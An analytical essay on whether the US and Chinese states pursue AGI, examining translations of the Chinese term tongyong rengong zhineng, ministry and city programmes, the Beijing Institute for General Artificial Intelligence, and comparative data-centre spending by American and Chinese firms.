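The US government is arguably aiming at AGI. Trump's officials describe AI as a race that the country must win, work closely with the companies that want AGI, and remove rules that might slow those companies down. When Trump announced the task force, he said that many people consider superintelligence bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Ben Buchanan, who advised Joe Biden on AI, was more specific. He said in March 2025 that he expected extraordinarily capable systems to arrive, probably during Trump's second term.

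Other officials close to Trump have dismissed the idea. In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong, because the leading models performed at similar levels. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong". Sacks preferred to judge the race by the market share of American technology, which fits the export programme.

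Sacks and Krishnan were reacting to one disappointing release, and models have improved greatly since, so their remarks are a poor guide to what the White House believed at the end of 2026. Trump told reporters on 4 December that the technology "might be too super" at times and needed some care. But the remarks do help in interpreting the Action Plan, which the White House had published only weeks earlier. It is unlikely that the administration was then following a plan for AGI that two of its main AI advisers thought misguided.

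The texts fit a mixed policy of dominance, exports and adoption much better than a government pursuit of AGI. Washington is still not neutral, because the administration has chosen to let companies decide where the technology goes, and several of them have chosen AGI or superintelligence. Faster permits and fewer state laws help those companies whatever officials think of the goal. But they also help a company building better accounting software, so deregulation is weak evidence that officials want AGI in particular.

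Neither the US Action Plan nor China's AI+ Opinions mentions AGI. Analysts often treat the Chinese omission as a sign that Beijing does not want AGI, but the same standard has to apply to both countries. China's 15th Five-Year Plan does encourage the exploration of *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general AI), though the term's meaning there is unclear. On national strategies alone, Beijing looks slightly more interested in general AI than Washington.

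## What tongyong rengong zhineng means in official documents

Judging by their national plans, Beijing seems slightly more interested in general AI than Washington, but only because China's 15th Five-Year Plan includes the term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The term can mean AGI, in which case the Chinese state has endorsed research toward machines that match people, or general-purpose AI, in which case it may only have asked for better versions of the technology chatbot users already have. Specialists translate the plan both ways, and they are similarly divided over the State Council's 2017 AI plan and an April 2023 Politburo statement.

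### How one term came to have two meanings

*Rengong* (人工) means "artificial" and *zhineng* (智能) means "intelligence", and together they form the ordinary Chinese term for AI. *Tongyong* (通用) is harder to translate. *Yong* means "use" and *tong* suggests something shared or passing through, so a *tongyong* part is one that fits many machines. *Tongyong* also translates "General" in General Motors. The whole term literally translates as "general-use artificial intelligence".

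In "artificial general intelligence", "general" describes the intelligence, whereas *tongyong* describes artificial intelligence as a whole. In their interview with Kuo, Hannas and Chang attribute the Chinese term to Pei Wang, who meant AGI despite the different word order. Wang was a colleague of Ben Goertzel, who popularised the English term in the early 2000s. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because he thought people might misunderstand "GAI".

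People who draft official documents today need not mean what Wang meant by the term. It is also the natural Chinese for "general-purpose AI", so a writer with only ChatGPT in mind could easily use the same six characters. Yan Hongxiu's article on the word *tong* in this term distinguishes two kinds of generality. AI can be general because it is not limited to one field, or because it resembles human intelligence. Yan argues that anyone seeking that resemblance has to treat intelligence as a whole and also consider human biology.

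Chinese also has clearer terms for very powerful AI. *Qiang rengong zhineng* (强人工智能) means "strong AI", the kind Gao Wen wrote about in *People's Daily* in 2025. *Chaoji zhineng* (超级智能) means superintelligence. Some writers use the English abbreviations. When the Jamestown Foundation quotes Eddie Wu of Alibaba in Chinese, "AGI" and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) appear in English. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an article by Rong and Hu for the Chinese army's newspaper, also uses the English abbreviation in its headline and describes AGI as intelligence on a par with human intelligence.

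The Five-Year Plan uses none of these clearer terms in its part on digital technology. Elsewhere it puts "REITs" in brackets after the Chinese term for real-estate investment trusts, so it could have done the same with "AGI".

### The official uses from 2017 to 2026

| Document | Chinese phrase and literal rendering | Read as general-purpose AI | Read as AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan, July 2017 | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论: "data-driven general-use artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" | Data-driven mathematical models and theory for general-purpose AI | Data-driven mathematical models and theory for AGI |
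| Politburo readout, April 2023 | 要重视通用人工智能发展: "must attach importance to general-use artificial intelligence development" | Take the development of general-purpose AI seriously | Take the development of AGI seriously |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | 探索通用人工智能发展路径: "explore general-use artificial intelligence development path" | Explore ways to develop general-purpose AI | Explore pathways toward AGI |

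The Chinese State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) lists the term as a research topic but does not mention it in its goals for 2020, 2025 or 2030. The 2030 goal was to make China the world's primary AI innovation centre, with breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence. Qian thinks we can safely read the term in the plan as general-purpose AI. That is a little too confident, because Wang had coined it for AGI, and a mathematical theory of AGI is an ordinary research topic. Neither reading makes it one of the plan's goals.

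The Jamestown Foundation also cites the 2017 plan's call for AI with strong generalisation abilities. The Chinese word, *fanhua* (泛化), refers to how well a model performs on data outside its training set. Even a spam filter needs some ability to generalise, so the phrase is not evidence of an interest in AGI.

Before ChatGPT, official writers sometimes used *tongyong rengong zhineng* in a stronger sense. In *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, Irene and Westgarth describe a 2019 opinion article in the newspaper of China's top prosecutors about who should bear criminal responsibility for the acts of "AGI robots". That question matters most for machines that act with considerable independence.

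The Politburo statement of 28 April 2023 came from a meeting on the economy, and AI was one item among many. Members discussed weak demand, the property market and local government debt, according to Xinhua's *Chinese leadership analyzes economic situation, work* (2023). The sentence on AI follows one on new-energy vehicles, an industry that Beijing wanted to expand. In the same sentence, the Politburo also called for an environment friendly to innovation and for protection against risks. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, wrongly calls the meeting a study session, which would have dealt with AI alone.

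From the start, journalists and analysts translated the 2023 statement in different ways. Xinhua's English version used "artificial general intelligence". Jiang and Feng of the *South China Morning Post* also wrote "AGI", but they explained it as a more powerful version of current AI, which is much less than AGI usually means. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, chose "general artificial intelligence" and noted that the right translation depends on context. He also found that *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, had quoted the Politburo and defined the term as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This definition requires more than a wide range of uses, but it includes no comparison with people.

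In 2023, *People's Daily* explained *tongyong rengong zhineng* as the opposite of specialised AI. The contrast is natural in Chinese, because the usual word for "specialised" is *zhuanyong* (专用), literally "special-use". The explanation is weaker evidence against reading the term as AGI than it looks, because English writers often introduce AGI as the opposite of narrow AI. It supports reading the term as "general-purpose AI" only if its author thought that systems like ChatGPT were already general.

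The term appeared again in the Five-Year Plan in March 2026, in a section on models and algorithms. The sentence containing it first encourages innovation in multimodal AI (which combines text, images and sound), agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence (in which many systems work together), then mentions exploring development paths.

That phrase has no preposition in Chinese, so the choice of one in English can decide its meaning. *Fazhan lujing* (发展路径, "development path") can mean the route to a new technology or the future course of an existing one. Qian writes of pathways "toward" AGI, which implies that AGI does not exist yet. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), which reported on the draft, refers to development paths "of" AGI.

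### Arguments for "general-purpose AI"

CSET's translators give the clearest defence of this reading in a note to their English version of Yuan's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an interview with Zhu Songchun. They accept that both translations are possible but say that Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI rather than AI that resembles human cognition. They are well placed to judge this because they translate many Chinese policy documents. Zhu is an awkward example, though, because he wants much more from general AI than a wide range of uses.

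Trade and research publications provide better examples. In June 2024, China Electronics News (2024) reported that AI had already entered the stage of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, represented by large models. If the term meant AGI, the newspaper would have been announcing that AGI had arrived. The article discussed the upcoming 15th Five-Year Plan, so people were using the term this way in discussing the plan less than two years before it came out.

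A slide report on the *tongyong rengong zhineng* industry by CCID (2025), a research institute under the industry ministry, starts with market figures for large language models. Its contents page also lists the "development path" of this industry, which already exists, using the same words as the Five-Year Plan. Both publications show that people close to industrial policy use the term for present-day AI, though neither can establish what the Politburo or the State Council means by it.

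The timing of the 2023 statement also supports this reading. ChatGPT had been out for five months, and officials needed a name for a program that could write code, translate and answer questions without separate training for each task. After the meeting, Beijing's city government issued measures with the term in their title, and Heide shows that these were largely about computing power and data for large models. The timing is not conclusive, however, because OpenAI had always described AGI as its purpose, and officials impressed by ChatGPT may have taken an interest in that goal as well as the product.

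### Arguments for "AGI"

Hannas and Chang claim that the Chinese and English terms are interchangeable, based on thousands of Chinese AI documents in which writers often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term. *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), published in a Chinese automation journal, does this. The practice is good evidence of what scientists mean, and scientists advise the government. But researchers who add the English show which meaning they intend, and the central documents contain no such clarification.

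Xinhua's English reports are more useful because Xinhua is the state news agency. It translated the term as "artificial general intelligence" in 2023 and again in 2026. Its translators have no authority to define policy and may just have used the standard equivalent. But the government had three years to correct the translation if it thought "AGI" seriously misled foreign readers, and it evidently saw no need to.

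Qian bases her argument on the Five-Year Plan. Right after its sentence on *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the plan promotes developing *tongyong da moxing* (通用大模型), "general-purpose large models", in parallel with industry-specific models. She argues that the plan therefore treats AGI and general-purpose models as separate tracks, and that readers can no longer assume *tongyong rengong zhineng* means general-purpose AI.

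The Chinese text supports part of this. The two terms appear in separate sentences with different verbs. The drafters want to "promote" (推动) general-purpose models but "explore" (探索) paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. If the terms meant the same thing, the second sentence would largely repeat the first, so *tongyong rengong zhineng* in the plan probably means something beyond the large models that Chinese companies already sell.

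This something is not necessarily human-level AI. The word *tongyong* appears in both sentences, and in "general-purpose large models" it can only mean general-purpose, because the drafters contrast it with *zhuanyong*, the word for specialised AI. It would be a little odd for the word to change meaning between the two sentences. General-purpose AI could also be a broad category that includes large models, agents, robots and swarms. A planner could easily want to explore types other than large models without having human-level intelligence in mind.

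The verb "explore" is less revealing than it seems, because the same plan uses it for things the drafters want to try out or have not settled, whether difficult science or ordinary administration. The plan also proposes to explore offshore computing facilities, spring and autumn holidays for schoolchildren, and rules on who owns AI-generated work.

Qian adds that the plan's wording resembles what Chinese scientists had already said about routes to AGI. In 2024 Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, described combining general and specialised models as a path to AGI, and in 2025 Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua spoke of swarms of agents that create collective intelligence. The resemblance is suggestive, but the State Council was already promoting swarm intelligence in 2017. Zhou's idea also fits poorly with Qian's argument about separate tracks, because if general and industry-specific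 models together lead to AGI, the plan's two sentences describe parts of one effort.

The most defensible translation for 2026 therefore falls between "general-purpose AI" and "AGI". The term means AI that is more general than today's large models, with no stated level that it must reach. An official who wants AGI can accept that wording, and so can one who wants a factory robot that does several jobs. For 2023, "general-purpose AI" fits the economic context and the later explanations better than "AGI". The 2017 phrase is too short to determine which translation is right.

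### What Chinese scientists mean by it

Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* reports that academics and company leaders in China often mean quite different things by the term, and that companies may have no agreed definition even internally. Officials could have borrowed the term from any of these people.

Zhu gives one of the most precise definitions. In an interview translated by CSET, he says general AI must be able to complete an unlimited range of tasks, identify for itself what needs doing, and make decisions based on its own values instead of passively following data. Today's chatbots fall well short of the last requirement in particular. Zhu's institute measures progress with the Tong Test, which assesses both abilities and values. He based it on tests of infant development.

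Zhu applies the idea to Tongtong, a simulated child. According to Geopolitechs, she began in a small room with a table of toys, learned to pick them up and stack them, and then moved to a three-bedroom apartment with simulated parents, grandparents and a younger brother. Later she went to a kindergarten and then a virtual town. Zhu calls Tongtong the first AGI agent, although she cannot match an adult at most mental work. He uses AGI to mean a way of growing and acting, which a system can have before it reaches human ability.

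Other scientists put more weight on the physical world. According to Qian's summary, Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo in April 2025, thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive, act in and adapt to their physical and social surroundings. That description would fit a capable household robot that could not do an accountant's job. An official who took the term "AGI" straight from Zheng would not necessarily mean the system that OpenAI or Anthropic expects.

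### How much half a sentence can show

In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, the half-sentence on *tongyong rengong zhineng* appears in Chapter 12 of 62. Qian notes that AGI is missing from the plan's executive summary. The plan sets numerical targets of more than 80% for the mechanisation of crop farming and about 86% for good water quality near the coast, but none for general AI.

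However, the phrase was probably included deliberately. AI Safety in China points out that much of the plan's language on AI repeats the AI+ Opinions of August 2025 nearly word for word, and it describes this phrase as the most novel addition. Someone therefore chose to add it after August, and the officials who approved the final text kept it. Five-year plans influence budgets and what officials get credit for, so a laboratory seeking money for general AI research can now cite national policy in its application.

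Both groups of analysts that have looked closely at the phrase, Trivium China and AI Safety in China, find it cautious. Trivium's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* suggests that Beijing may doubt that making current models larger is the only route to more general AI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. AI Safety in China sees no sign that Beijing has a near date in mind for general AI or is confident in one approach. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds the plan's overall tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 highest-rated language models.

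The 2017 plan used the same Chinese term, so Trivium China is right to call this the first mention of AGI in a major national policy document only if the term's meaning changed between 2017 and 2026. It may have, since the technology changed enormously, but the 2026 text contains no new definition.

### Wording that would settle the question

An official definition would be the best evidence of what *tongyong rengong zhineng* means. If the State Council or a ministry described it as AI that "reaches or exceeds the human level" (达到或超过人类水平) across mental work, the case for translating it as "AGI" would be very strong. If an official glossary gave current large models as examples, as China Electronics News does, "general-purpose AI" would be the right translation. An official document that added "AGI" in brackets after the term would be weaker evidence, because Jiang and Feng use the abbreviation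 for something only modestly better than existing systems, and Zhu uses it for Tongtong.

Even a clear definition would not show how much Beijing wants the technology. Better evidence would be the word "achieve" (实现) in place of "explore", along with a date, a budget and an agency responsible for the result. The 2017 plan had some of this detail for the AI industry, whose core businesses were to exceed 1 trillion yuan by 2030. Such detail is most likely to appear when a ministry carries out the Five-Year Plan's section on models and algorithms, because officials have to describe what they want built when they invite bids for a research project.

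## What city programmes and state-backed institutes show

Ministries and cities have invited bids for projects under the name *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Since 2020, the state has also backed an institute devoted entirely to AGI.

### The industry ministry's call of 2023

In August 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) invited companies, universities and institutes to take on projects in four "future industries". MIIT's *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2023) covers the metaverse, humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and general AI (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). It lists 19 tasks for humanoid robots and 12 for general AI.

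The ministry's list of 12 general AI tasks includes chips, computing clusters, training data and software for managing AI risks. It also includes language, speech, vision and multimodal models, and applications in manufacturing, public services, science and information security. The most ambitious item is a multimodal model with a trillion parameters. None of the tasks requires a system to match human performance across the range of mental work.

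The ministry wanted its cluster of at least 1,024 AI processors to supply more than 500 petaflops by 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). It seems to have planned the cluster around a chip on the same list with a target of 500 teraflops, because 1,024 of those chips would supply 512 petaflops. ChinaTalk compared the cluster with American ones that had about 98 times as many processors. That comparison is almost two years old, but it is fair because it dates from the year of the ministry's deadline.

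The cluster was also small by Chinese standards. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, wrote in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that training a large base model takes a cluster of 10,000 processors. It considers centres with hundreds of petaflops suitable for fine-tuning, running finished models, and training models with up to about ten billion parameters.

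The ministry's figure of 1,024 was a minimum, however. Li (2025) reported in *国产万卡超集群真机亮相 中科曙光发布scaleX系统* that the Chinese supercomputer maker Sugon exhibited a cluster of 10,240 accelerators in December 2025. The 2023 target therefore shows how much the ministry was prepared to ask for to support general AI, which was much less than Chinese industry could build two years later.

MIIT did not specify a funding amount. It asked provinces, cities and state-owned companies to provide policy support, funds and other resources for the projects they nominated. It planned to shortlist up to five bidders for each task, give them two years, and then choose up to three winners.

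MIIT repeated the exercise in *关于组织开展2025年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025), this time listing quantum technology, atomic-scale manufacturing and clean hydrogen as the future industries. It dropped general AI and the metaverse. A separate list of AI tasks, *2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南* (2025), has "new industrialisation" in its title and sets a 2027 target for AI training chips with at least 90% of the performance of advanced foreign ones. Official ambitions for AI hardware evidently did not depend on the AGI label.

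### Cities and provinces

The city of Beijing moved first, announcing measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng* at the end of May 2023, a month after the Politburo mentioned the term. It also announced a plan to become an AI hub by 2025, according to China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023). Only one of the 21 measures published by the Beijing Municipal Government (2023) concerns new paths to general AI, through basic theory, general agents, embodied intelligence and brain-inspired systems. Six others promote applications, from medicine to self-driving cars. The official English version calls all of these "AGI technologies", including customer support in finance.

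The city of Beijing was short of computing power, and it planned a partnership between Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre to pool and subsidise the available supply. Heide expected developers of large models in Beijing to get priority. W.Media's *Beijing Collaborates with Major Tech Firms to Boost AI Technology* (2023) reports an aim of more than ten commercial applications a year.

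The 2023 measures contain no budget. Beijing wanted its core AI industry to reach 300 billion yuan ($42.3 billion) by 2025, according to *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector* (Jin, 2023), but this was a target for the industry's size, not city spending. The follow-up, *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)* (translated by CSET, 2024), cites the 2023 measures but takes its name from the national AI+ programme.

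Anhui, an inland province, adopted a general AI plan for 2023 to 2025. Under that plan, it co-hosted a national contest in the city of Wuhu that attracted more than 300 teams. The Jamestown Foundation reports that winners could get financing and publicity, and some could get provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up locally. Guangdong also announced an initiative. ChinaTalk's Believer pointed out that such local plans cover brain-inspired AI and causal reasoning as well as language models. The Skeptic replied that the details mostly concern health care, government services and traffic.

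Shanghai's programme is the most research-oriented. In April 2025 the city invited bids for projects in embodied, scientific, spatial, swarm and brain-inspired intelligence, which it called priorities in the development of general AI. Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展2025年新一代通用人工智能创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025) calls for work on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of AI systems to lose old skills as they learn new ones, which is an obstacle to AI that keeps learning as people do. But applicants had to explain the industrial value of their projects, and the suggested uses include drug discovery, weather warnings and fleets of drones.

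| Programme | What officials asked for | Stated money | Stated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing measures, May 2023 | Compute, data, large models, six fields of application, and one measure on new paths | No budget; subsidised compute through a partnership | None |
| MIIT call, August 2023 | 12 tasks, from chips to information security | None; nominating bodies to help | At least 1,024 processors and more than 500 petaflops |
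| Anhui plan, 2023–2025 | A national contest for applications of general AI | Some subsidies worth millions of dollars | None reported |
| Shanghai call, April 2025 | Two-year projects in five research fields | An existing city fund and district money, for outstanding projects only | None |

### Why the label spreads

Local officials have good reasons to use a term that Beijing favours. MIIT let each province nominate up to 15 projects in each of the four future industries, and gave cities such as Wuhan and Hangzhou up to three more outside their province's quota. A city that could present a local company's work as general AI therefore had a chance of national recognition. Anhui and Shanghai were also competing for companies as much as for scientific results. Anhui tied its subsidies to projects that moved there, and Shanghai accepted bids only from organisations registered in the city.

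Inner Mongolia is an even clearer case. In December 2023 it held a general AI contest in Ulanqab that drew more than 120 companies. The region is one of eight national data-centre hubs, so it benefits from attracting AI companies whatever the event is called.

The metaverse, which MIIT promoted in the same call, had already spread in this way. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2023) invited bids for metaverse projects, including virtual copies of production lines, in much the same format it used for general AI two years later. By the end of 2023, *工业元宇宙创新城市白皮书* (2023), a white paper on the industrial metaverse, had studied ten cities with both metaverse policies and business parks for the industry. A municipal programme named after general AI is weak evidence of a race to AGI, just as these programmes were weak evidence of a race to build the metaverse.

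Still, programmes with a fashionable label can fund serious work. A scientist in Shanghai who wanted to build AGI could have used the 2025 call to fund research on memory or robots, even if the officials were mainly interested in local industry. General AI has also lasted longer than the metaverse as a national priority, since the term returned in the Five-Year Plan in March 2026.

### The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence

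The best evidence that the state pays for research on AGI in the full sense is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Zhu Songchun founded it in 2020, after 28 years in the United States, with support from the city and the national science and education ministries. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes it as the only Chinese laboratory that openly has AGI as its sole mission. BIGAI's logo forms part of the character *tong* from the letters A, G and I, which makes it unusually clear that the institute uses *tongyong rengong zhineng* to mean AGI.

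The state has continued to support the institute. According to its July 2026 brochure, BIGAI has run a national key laboratory with Peking University since 2023 and has a doctoral programme backed by the education ministry. Peking and Tsinghua universities also have special undergraduate classes in general AI, which Zhu set up in 2021. In 2025 the Party leadership and the State Council named Zhu a national model worker.

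Zhu does not think China should copy the American focus on language models. In a January 2025 speech translated by CSET, Yuan records him arguing for several routes at once, including models of human cognition and systems that learn from little data. Zhu objects that language models need enormous amounts of text. He thinks an intelligent system should learn from a few examples and then handle many kinds of task, as a child does, an approach he calls "small data, big task".

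His design has two parts. One represents the agent's values, meaning what it wants and how much. The other represents how the physical world and society work. The values drive the agent to set itself tasks, and its knowledge of the world helps it carry them out.

BIGAI has built many of the tools for this approach, including an operating system, a programming language, simulated environments and the Tong Test. The test grades vision, language, cognition, movement and learning on five levels. The institute says Tongtong, its simulated girl, has reached the intelligence of a child of five or six. BIGAI designed both Tongtong and the test, so the result needs independent confirmation. In 2026 it presented Tong Brain, software that lets robots perceive a scene, reason about it and act.

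The institute's commercial results are more modest than its aims. Its software helps teachers prepare lessons in more than 100 schools and monitors sound for leaks of molten metal at six aluminium companies. Both uses are valuable, but neither requires AGI. By early 2026, language models, which Zhu had advised China not to depend on, were writing most of MiniMax's new code. Such models have so far acquired a much wider range of skills than Tongtong, though Zhu could still be right that they lack something essential.

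Publicity for BIGAI can make outside endorsement look stronger than it is. The brochure lists a 2025 feature in the journal *Science* among the institute's achievements, but BIGAI and a Peking University institute supported the article, according to a note under *AI gets a mind of its own* on BIGAI's website.

BIGAI's brochure does not give its budget or staff numbers. The Guardian's 2025 profile of Zhu calls it "lavishly funded", and by the standards of a university laboratory it probably is. The best indication of its scale is the money raised by companies associated with it. The largest fundraiser, 暗物智能, has raised more than 1 billion yuan, a robotics company more than 100 million, and a chip company almost 100 million. By comparison, DeepSeek raised over 50 billion yuan in a single round in 2026, and by ChinaTalk's count Microsoft had put $14 billion into OpenAI by early 2025. Sums raised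 by spin-offs are only a rough guide to a state institute's resources, but BIGAI would need an extraordinarily large undisclosed budget to match the scale of a frontier company.

Some of this difference follows from BIGAI's theory. CSET notes that BIGAI chose not to build very large language models, so it needs much less computing power than OpenAI or DeepSeek. But its associates are not relying on small data alone. The chip company advertises that its chip, which it calls the first designed for AGI, is especially suitable for very large mixture-of-experts models, the kind DeepSeek builds.

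### Wuhan as a test bed

Zhu regards embodiment, in which AI learns by acting through a real or simulated body, as a precondition for AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) argues that the inland city of Wuhan is testing this idea on a very large scale. According to the paper, factories, shops and public services use AI, the AI learns from that use, and the city then uses the improved AI. The paper argues that this cycle produces AGI if it continues for long enough.

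Wuhan AI Research, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, opened in 2021 and planned to hire 200 researchers. It worked with the Institute of Automation and Huawei to develop Zidong Taichu, a model for text, images and sound with a claimed 100 billion parameters. Peking University led the creation of a second institute in 2022, with Zhu as its chief scientist. That institute is developing a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society for predicting the effects of policies. The simulator had reached version 1.0 by October 2024, and a BIGAI scientist later said it could represent millions of people.

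Wuhan also has a lot of computing power, with a projected total of 30,000 petaflops in 2025. But its main AI computing centre had only 400 petaflops in September 2024, less than the ministry's target for a single cluster. The centre had reportedly served 300 companies by then.

The connection between these facilities and AGI is mostly inferred. Hannas and colleagues describe the city's businesses as "grist" for the evolving AI, but the users they single out do things like gene sequencing and interpreting satellite images. They give no example of a model that became more general by learning from such work. Zidong Taichu is a large model of a fairly familiar kind, although its developers want it to keep evolving in open environments.

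The social simulator is also an odd example of embodiment, because its agents live in a human-designed virtual world. Zhu said it would help to manage very large cities and monitor the movement of people. A city government could want that for administration and surveillance without any interest in AGI. But BIGAI connects the simulator with AGI. It regards individual agents like Tongtong as a first level and whole societies of agents as a second, and it hopes eventually to simulate up to ten billion agents.

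Hannas and colleagues are less certain about a national rollout than some of their wording implies. They refer to "plans for a nationwide rollout" in their introduction, but in their recommendations they say Beijing would extend the project if it succeeded or showed promise. Their evidence is Wuhan AI Research's slogan about serving the whole country, two earlier national pilots that began in Wuhan, and research on a similar simulator at Tsinghua. They also say that a 2025 funding guide from the National Natural Science Foundation confirms state backing for the simulator, but the passage they quote supports realistic simulations in general and mentions neither Wuhan nor its simulator.

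Three months later, the State Council's AI+ Opinions encouraged social experiments with AI but did not adopt the theory that filling a city with AI would produce AGI.

### The size of the state effort

State money reaches research whose leaders describe it as a path to AGI. The known amounts are small by the standards of frontier AI, with local subsidies in the millions of dollars and a ministry target of about a thousand processors. According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, an earlier national AI "megaproject" divided its $300 million budget among dozens of small research projects. The largest gap in these figures is BIGAI's undisclosed budget.

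A crash programme would concentrate money, chips and researchers on a few attempts to build AGI quickly. Zhu seems to have wanted something like that, because in statements to state bodies he compared his work to "two bombs, one satellite", China's Cold War programme for nuclear weapons and a satellite. He got an institute, a shared laboratory and a supply of students, while other officials funded quite different approaches in Shanghai and Wuhan. Hannas and colleagues consider this variety a strength, and they may be right. But a government that expected AGI within a few years would probably give its favourite approach much more support.

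Nothing public from 2025 or 2026 shows that this has changed. BIGAI would have every reason to advertise a place in a national crash programme, but its July 2026 brochure promotes laboratories, courses and start-ups instead. A secret programme, however, would not appear in a brochure. The state could try to assemble a larger effort from local governments' computing centres, some of which have spare capacity. Many of these centres are too small to train a frontier model on their own, so officials would first have to move chips into much larger clusters.

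## What spending on compute shows

State programmes for general AI have been small, but companies in both countries also buy computing power, and their budgets are a useful check on what they say. Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people want from what they choose to pay for. Building AGI by current methods would take very large clusters of chips. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek thinks he needs 50,000 of Nvidia's newer chips just to match the size of the biggest American models. A company that expects current methods to produce AGI soon therefore has a strong reason to buy large numbers of chips.

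A data centre that can train a frontier model can also be used to run chatbots or be rented to a carmaker, so building one doesn't show that a company is pursuing AGI. Low spending doesn't show a lack of interest either, because a company that wants 100,000 chips and can't get them may spend no more than one that doesn't want them. Researchers who expect AGI to come from methods that need less compute, as Zhu Songchun does, could also believe in it firmly and spend little.

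### What the companies spent

According to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026), capital expenditure by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta totals more than $720 billion for 2026, nearly three times the 2024 level. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which for these companies now means mostly data centres and chips.

The table below compares the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. The Chinese figures come from Tencent's results announcement and Eastmoney's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026), converted at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar for both years. The American figures for 2026 come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and those for 2025 are calculated from its growth rates. Microsoft's amounts are Fitzgerald's totals minus the amounts for the other three companies.

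| Company | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 | Longer period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 31.5 billion yuan ($4.7 billion) | 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) | 118 billion yuan, April–September 2026 |
| Tencent | 13.0 billion yuan ($1.9 billion) | 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) | 166 billion yuan, January–September 2026 |
| Amazon | About $36 billion | $78.7 billion | About $220 billion expected in 2026 |
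| Google | About $24 billion | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion expected in 2026 |
| Microsoft | About $35 billion | About $45 billion | About $170 billion expected in 2026 |
| Meta | About $19 billion | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion expected in 2026 |

The four American companies spent almost 11 times as much as Alibaba and Tencent in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 17 times a year earlier. The gap narrowed mostly because Tencent's spending rose more than sixfold. Some of that increase came from advance payments under long-term contracts. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said these made the company's payments abnormally high in the second and third quarters, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026).

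Not all of this money buys computing power. Tencent's figure also covers offices, land and intellectual property, and only about 65% of Amazon's spending in the quarter went to its cloud business.

ByteDance, Baidu and China's state telecom operators also build data centres, so the gap between the two countries is smaller than the gap between the four American companies and Alibaba and Tencent. But to close that second gap, the other Chinese buyers would have had to spend about $190 billion in three months, nearly ten times what Alibaba and Tencent spent together.

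The American total has gaps as well. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI relies heavily on partners for its computing power, including Microsoft and the data-centre venture Stargate. ChinaTalk reported in early 2025 that Stargate was intended to spend $100 billion a year.

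The gap may widen again. In January 2026 the four large American companies expected to spend at least $640 billion that year, and by October they expected $720–740 billion. Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027. Tencent expects its spending to stay near its 2026 peak through 2027.

### A worked comparison: Alibaba and Amazon

In early 2025 Alibaba promised to invest more than 380 billion yuan, then about $52.4 billion, in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. That was more than its total capital expenditure over the previous decade. ChinaTalk's Believer took the pledge as a sign that DeepSeek had changed Chinese ambitions. The Skeptic compared the pledge's annual average with American budgets for 2024.

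| Comparison | Alibaba, per year | Amazon, per year | Alibaba as a share of Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge against Amazon's 2024 spending | $17.5 billion | $77.8 billion | 22% |
| Pledge against Amazon's 2026 plan | $17.5 billion | $220 billion | 8% |
| Actual spending against Amazon's 2026 plan | About $35 billion | $220 billion | 16% |

Alibaba pledged only about a twelfth of what Amazon plans to spend in 2026. Comparing the pledge with Amazon's 2024 budget makes Alibaba look like a smaller but serious competitor, but this overstates Alibaba's position because the pledge covered the years after 2024, when Amazon's budget nearly tripled.

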